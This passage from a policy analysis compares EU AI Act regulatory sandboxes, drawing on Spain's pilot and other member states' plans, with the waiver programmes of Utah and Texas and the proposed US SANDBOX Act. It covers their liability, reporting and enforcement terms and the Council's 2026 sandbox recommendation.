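Eleven of the 12 systems completed the pilot. The ministry did not name the one that dropped out or explain why it left. The result suggests that a company with a nearly finished product can work through the requirements in about a year with a lot of support. It is much weaker evidence about companies working alone with the guides, because the participants were volunteers the ministry chose partly for the quality of their technical proposals.

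The pilot cost about €4.3 million, or roughly €390,000 for each system that finished. That figure overstates the cost of a place if the money also paid for developing the guides, as it probably did, and other countries can now use those guides for free. But even at half that figure, supporting 50 companies a year would cost an authority almost €10 million annually.

The decree required the ministry to publish a report with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. The ministry promised the report again in January 2025 but does not seem to have published it yet. Participants' accounts are also hard to find, and the ministry needs a company's consent to use the company's practices as an example. Nearly all the public evidence therefore comes from the organisers. Other countries can't see which duties caused the most trouble, how many hours companies spent on them, or whether the systems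 became any safer.

Even a good evaluation could not show whether protection from fines works, because the high-risk duties did not apply at any point during the pilot and there were no fines for breaching them. Participants received a certificate and an assessment of their results, but no notified body had to take either into account, so it is still untested whether an exit report speeds up a conformity assessment.

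### Progress elsewhere

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) sorted the member states by their progress as of June 2025. Only Spain had a sandbox running. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were actively preparing one, while Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had declared plans. Sixteen countries had announced no detailed plans, and Greece is missing from the lists. The European Parliamentary Research Service still used these figures in April 2026, but they are a poor guide to the current position. Finland, for instance, had expected its rules to take effect in February 2026.

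Spain has no successor to its pilot yet. AESIA plans further calls under an AI bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026, and the ministry's August 2026 overview still listed it as a bill. The bill would let authorities that supervise particular sectors open their own sandboxes. It would also require bodies that protect fundamental rights to take part in every sandbox, whereas the recitals of the EU's implementing act call for this only "as appropriate".

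Germany simulated the procedure before opening a sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur, the digital ministry of the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner began the simulation in May 2025 and published their final report in March 2026. They worked through two cases from medical AI and wrote a document setting out the high-risk requirements for medical devices. A simulation can show officials where the procedure stalls, but not whether companies would join a real sandbox.

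EUSAiR, a two-year EU-funded project, offered something similar across borders. From October 2025 to June 2026, its pilots gave companies of any size expert advice and a chance to test their systems for compliance in real or simulated conditions. The organisers had room for up to 90 cases, far more than Spain, but this was the pilots' capacity rather than the number of companies that took part.

### Will authorities cope, and will companies come?

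Ahern doubts that national authorities have the capacity to run sandboxes well. An official advising on hiring software needs to understand machine learning, discrimination law and data protection, and few people know all three. Experience with sandboxes in financial technology may help a little. By Ahern's lists, eight of the ten countries that had an AI sandbox or concrete plans for one had already run one for finance, compared with at least half of the other 16. Using outside experts, as Spain did, is one way around the shortage, but Spain's 40 experts worked unpaid, and 27 countries seem unlikely to find that many volunteers every year.

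Ahern also worries about coordination. Two authorities might give different answers to the same question, and both answers might differ from the technical standards when these are finally published. Spain's guides run the second risk because AESIA published them before the standards existed.

Companies also have reasons to stay out of a sandbox. The lack of exemptions may deter some, and so may liability for harm. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance to cover that liability. Participants must also show a regulator their trade secrets and shortcomings. Large firms can pay for lawyers and private testing instead. Once standards are available, following them will give any company a presumption of conformity, which a sandbox can't provide.

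The Spanish pilot offers some evidence against this. It drew more than three applications per place in about five weeks that included Christmas, and large firms such as Airbus and Adevinta took part. But participation was free and included intensive advice when there were no standards to follow. Demand could fall once the standards appear, at least among companies that can afford to apply them on their own.

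### Choosing the easiest sandbox

Ahern expects companies to engage in "sandbox arbitrage", where they deliberately choose a lenient authority. The European Parliamentary Research Service also warned about this in April 2026. An authority keen to attract AI companies could gain a reputation for being lenient.

A lenient authority's guidance could protect a company from fines throughout the EU, but once the product was on sale, authorities in other countries could still find that it broke the law and demand changes. A company that wants to sell across Europe therefore has good reason to prefer an authority that finds problems early. The temptation to choose a lenient authority is greater for a company that mainly wants a favourable document to show investors.

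Spain's pilot gave firms little room to shop among national sandboxes, because applicants had to be based in Spain or belong to a Spanish-led group. The AI Act gives small firms priority access to sandboxes without any such national condition.

The implementing act's common procedure and templates should stop authorities from competing through looser entry rules or vaguer reports. They are less likely to make officials equally demanding, because two authorities can fill in the same template and still disagree about how much human oversight is enough. Ahern therefore wants authorities to compare their advice regularly through the European Artificial Intelligence Board. Published exit reports would help them do this, but a company that was treated leniently has little reason to consent to full publication.

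Joint sandboxes would do more to address national authorities' unequal resources. Several small countries could share one team of specialists, and companies would have fewer authorities to choose between. But Ahern found no member state pursuing this option in June 2025, and few encouraging precedents from finance.

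## Whether EU sandboxes differ in kind from US waivers

Officials in Utah and Texas can grant a company a waiver, under which a named legal duty does not apply to it, or is not enforced against it, for a set time. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has proposed similar waivers for federal regulations. Authorities under the EU AI Act have no general power to grant such waivers, but the terms of the American texts make the two models less different than this suggests.

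### Utah's agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since 6 May 2026, such an agreement lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. It can also give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty, reduce its fines, or set other conditions. The head of the relevant agency must also join the agreement.

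An agreement lasts up to 12 months. Since May, the office has been able to extend it twice instead of once, for a total of three years. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The company must still follow any law that the agreement does not lift or clarify.

The office's early agreements covered ElizaChat's mental health app for teenagers and Dentacor's tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. A licensed provider must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days.

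Doctronic faces a legal obstacle because software has no licence to practise medicine. The state's licensing division is therefore a party to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The division will not use its normal remedies against the company while it keeps to the terms, but other state bodies can still use theirs. The agreement does not waive any privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure law.

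Before a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. Each month it reports how many requests the software accepted and refused, and how often reviewing doctors agreed with those decisions. It must also report complaints and any harm to health that it learns of. Injured patients can sue Doctronic as usual, and the company must cover claims against the office and the licensing division. Doctronic needs written permission to mention the agreement in advertising, which makes it less useful for impressing investors than an EU exit report might be.

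The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement too late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day. The pilot was still running on 6 May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The pilot's original 12-month term ends in January 2027. The dispute shows that the professionals who know the risks best may have no say in a negotiated waiver.

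### Texas and the federal bill

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, provides for a sandbox under the state's Department of Information Resources. A participant can test an AI system on the Texas market without a licence, registration or other authorisation that it would normally need. Any agency that would otherwise regulate the participant must also approve the test.

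During the test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish the participant for violating a waived law. But officials can't waive the Act's own prohibitions, including those on AI intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The sandbox chapter doesn't protect participants from private lawsuits.

Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. A company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal regulations, and the agencies responsible for those regulations would review the request. An agency that missed its deadline would be treated as having no objection, and the White House office could overrule a refusal. State law would still apply.

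| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (bill) | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can lift | State laws and rules named in the agreement | State licensing and other state rules, but not the Act's AI prohibitions | Federal regulations | No general power to waive duties; limited exceptions for some tests |
| Who decides | AI office and the relevant agency head | Department of Information Resources and the relevant agency | Federal agency, subject to the White House office | Competent authority decides on admission and agrees the plan |
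| Maximum length | 12 months, plus two extensions of 12 months | 36 months, longer for good cause | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | The period in the sandbox plan |
| Main reports | Terms vary; monthly for Doctronic | Quarterly, on performance, risks and feedback | Harmful incidents within 72 hours; yearly report by the White House office to Congress | Serious incidents; exit report by the authority |
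| Who pays for harm | Participant | Participant, under ordinary law | Participant, under ordinary law | Participant, under EU and national law |

The four designs differ most in which rules officials can lift, considerably in duration, and least in liability. Ten years is long enough for a company to build its entire business on a temporary exemption, which would then be politically difficult to end.

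### The hiring start-up in Texas

If our start-up took its applicant-ranking software, with the same bias against people over 50, to Texas instead of a European sandbox, its first problem would be that there are few requirements for the state to waive. Selling hiring software in Texas generally requires no special licence, and the state has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight.

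The start-up does have to worry about the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over and which Texas cannot waive. The Texas AI law prohibits only intentional discrimination, and a disparity in results alone doesn't prove intent. The start-up therefore probably hasn't broken that prohibition if the bias was accidental, and no waiver is available for deliberate bias. Officials might in theory waive parts of the state's own employment law, but it is hard to see why they would.

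A rejected applicant could sue the employer and perhaps the start-up too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has let applicants over 40 pursue claims against a software vendor on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The start-up would therefore write quarterly reports and get almost no relief in return. Unlike the AI Act, the Texas sandbox also does not require people to consent to a real-world test, so applicants might never learn that they had taken part in one.

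Doctronic would have the opposite problem in Europe. An AI Act authority could help it assess the risks of its software and prepare its documentation, but it could not authorise the software to prescribe where national law allows only doctors to do so. Protection from administrative fines would not help much, since the health authority could still order the company to stop.

### The case for a difference in kind

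*Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (Genicot and Moraes, 2025) identifies three things a sandbox may offer: relief from rules, a place to test, and guidance from a regulator. Few sandboxes offer all three to the same degree. The paper concludes that AI Act sandboxes mainly provide guidance.

One example of a sandbox built on relief from rules is in the Philippines, where the central bank let two telecommunications companies try out mobile money under relaxed rules in 2004. No specific rules for mobile money existed, and the bank issued guidelines five years later, after watching the trials. Utah follows much the same order, since its AI office must use what it learns to recommend legislation. The EU wrote a long statute first and then set up sandboxes to help companies comply with it.

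A participant in an AI Act sandbox is trying to satisfy the rules, and Article 57(12) protects it from fines if it makes an honest attempt and falls short. A US waiver removes the need to comply with the rules it covers, so Doctronic can do something that those rules would otherwise stop.

The two also apply at different stages. An AI Act sandbox prepares a system for the market, although it may include tests on real people, while Utah's agreements can cover ordinary commercial use. The Utah Legislature made this clearer in 2026 by replacing several references to development and testing with "use" and "deployment". Doctronic, for example, reaches the market through its agreement, at least for a while.

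The term "regulatory sandbox" has no agreed definition, as noted by Nabil, who supports sandboxes and works at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank. Whether a programme fits the term therefore can't settle whether EU sandboxes differ in kind from US waivers. Some people would reserve the term for programmes that grant exemptions. The OECD says a sandbox typically involves a temporary waiver or some flexibility. Genicot and Moraes point out that France's data protection authority calls its own programme a "sandbox" but not a "regulatory sandbox", because joining it removes no legal constraints. The European Commission takes the wider view that a sandbox must involve a regulator but need not offer an exemption.

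The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) rejects the focus on exemptions altogether. It describes the AI Act as an infrastructure for experiments that determines where they happen, whose knowledge counts and who bears the uncertainty. Authorities' annual reports, for example, can recommend changes to the Act. This is a useful correction, and it makes the EU's approach look more like Utah's, because both use sandboxes to improve the law. But a start-up deciding where to test still needs to know which duties apply in the meantime.

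### When authorities can't fine a breach

If authorities cannot punish the breach of a duty, that duty may work much like a suspended one. Genicot and Moraes themselves count the protection from fines as a form of regulatory flexibility. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this protection, and the legislators added it during the negotiations.

Utah's law strengthens this objection. The 2024 version defined mitigation through terms on restitution to users, time to correct violations, reduced fines and other tailored conditions. The 2026 amendments added the wording about using AI despite a law. If the size of the penalty were the test, a Utah agreement that merely reduced fines would be less generous than Article 57(12), which removes them altogether.

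Start-ups in EU sandboxes still have reasons other than fines to obey the rules. Authorities can still order corrections or stop a test, and once the product is on sale, the start-up must meet every applicable duty. A company that avoids the compliance work in the sandbox will have to do it later, without the sandbox's support.

American courts often treat the violation of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, so the type of waiver can also matter to injured people. If a waiver makes the conduct lawful, a claimant may lose that evidence, though the right to sue remains. If it only stops a regulator from enforcing the rule, the claimant can still cite the violation. Drafters of waivers should therefore specify which type they mean. In the EU, the advantage of being able to cite a violation is limited, because few of the AI Act's duties apply during a test.

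### What the waivers leave in place

Supporters of the American model dispute that it suspends the law. When Cruz introduced his bill, he argued that a sandbox was not a free pass and that people using AI would still have to obey the law. The Utah Department of Commerce describes its programme as temporarily removing regulatory barriers while monitoring the results, and stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement.

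The Doctronic agreement largely supports this. It leaves more law in place than it waives, and it requires more frequent reports than the AI Act requires of a sandbox participant. A patient might reasonably prefer a closely monitored waiver to a rule that still applies but that an understaffed authority rarely checks.

The consumer group Public Citizen nevertheless opposed Cruz's bill, arguing that it would make public safety optional for AI companies. The objection has more force against the federal bill than against Utah's programme, because a White House office that wants to promote AI could overrule the agency that knows the hazard. Its force also depends on which rule is waived, since waiving a safety check may do serious harm, while waiving an obsolete paperwork requirement does the public none. We cannot tell which kind of rule a company has been excused from by counting the laws that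 still apply to it.

### A broad statute and narrow rules

The contrast may have less to do with sandboxes than with the laws around them. For Doctronic, Utah lifts older rules that assume a human professional does the work; it has no general statute on high-risk AI to waive. The EU has a broad statute, and letting each authority waive parts of it would undermine the common market the statute is meant to create.

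Genicot and Moraes offer a related explanation. In finance and pharmaceuticals, a company often needs a licence or approval before it can sell anything, and a sandbox can let it start without one. Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems and need no regulator's permission, so an AI Act sandbox has no such requirement to waive, and advice is the obvious thing to offer.

This explains a good deal, but the EU could still have let authorities suspend the documentation duties for a year after launch, for example, and it did not. It grants most of its relief in the statute itself, as with real-world testing, which is open to any provider that meets the conditions. Genicot and Moraes see this testing regime, not the sandbox, as the part of the Act that removes legal barriers. In Utah, by contrast, officials negotiate relief with one company at a time. This lets them tailor the safeguards,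 but a competitor with a similar product may have to wait for its own agreement.

The two models also partly overlap. EU sandbox authorities can waive a few conditions on real-world testing. Utah has added "joint interpretation agreements", in which the AI office and another public body clarify how a state law applies to a company's technology. These do roughly what an AI Act sandbox does. They would suit our hiring start-up better than a waiver if a state rule were unclear enough to need interpretation.

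### Europeans who want more relief

European critics of the AI Act's sandboxes more often worry that companies will stay out than that the sandboxes are too generous to them. Genicot and Moraes cite several scholars, including Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger, who worry that liability for harm will deter developers from joining. Ahern also questions whether providers will join at all. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, describes a good sandbox as "collaborative compliance" but also wants regulators to refrain from enforcement where appropriate.

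The American programmes don't offer relief from liability either, so they are not a model for Europeans who want it. Utah requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state. Relief from specific rules after a product's launch would be closer to what the Americans offer. It would also depart further from the AI Act than relief from liability would, because the Act's sandboxes prepare companies for duties that begin at launch.

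Wider frustration with EU rules adds to the pressure. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports persistent concerns that EU digital laws discourage the use of new technology and delay products. The Digital Omnibus responded partly by postponing duties for everyone, which gives companies more time to comply and so reduces their need for individual exemptions.

### The Council's recommendation

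The general recommendation on sandboxes that member states agreed on 4 December 2026 accepts temporary exemptions, so the EU seems to support both help with compliance and exemption from the rules. The recommendation also covers the terms of participation, such as liability, intellectual property and a strategy for bringing the product to market afterwards. According to the Brussels Times, it also calls for procedures to end experiments that fail or could cause harm, and encourages cross-border sandboxes.

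The Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes that the Commission proposed in September does not turn AI Act sandboxes into waiver programmes, because a non-binding recommendation cannot amend a regulation. The Commission also meant it for other fields. Its press release, in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026), describes a common framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, and the AI Act already has its own sandbox rules. An authority that wanted to waive one of the Act's duties would still need a basis in the Act.

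The indirect effects could be larger. Divissenko reads the September proposal as simplification from below and argues that it could also help build a shared European culture of innovation. Simplification might happen when national authorities lift a rule for a trial, find it unnecessary, and then press for its repeal. That is close to Utah's approach of granting relief first and recommending legislation afterwards.

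A member state could also run both kinds of sandbox. A European counterpart of Doctronic might use the AI Act sandbox to prepare for the duties on high-risk medical software, while a separate national programme exempted it from the rule that only doctors may prescribe. The national programme could not waive the AI Act's duties. The company would need approval from two authorities, and patients might find it hard to tell which protections still applied.
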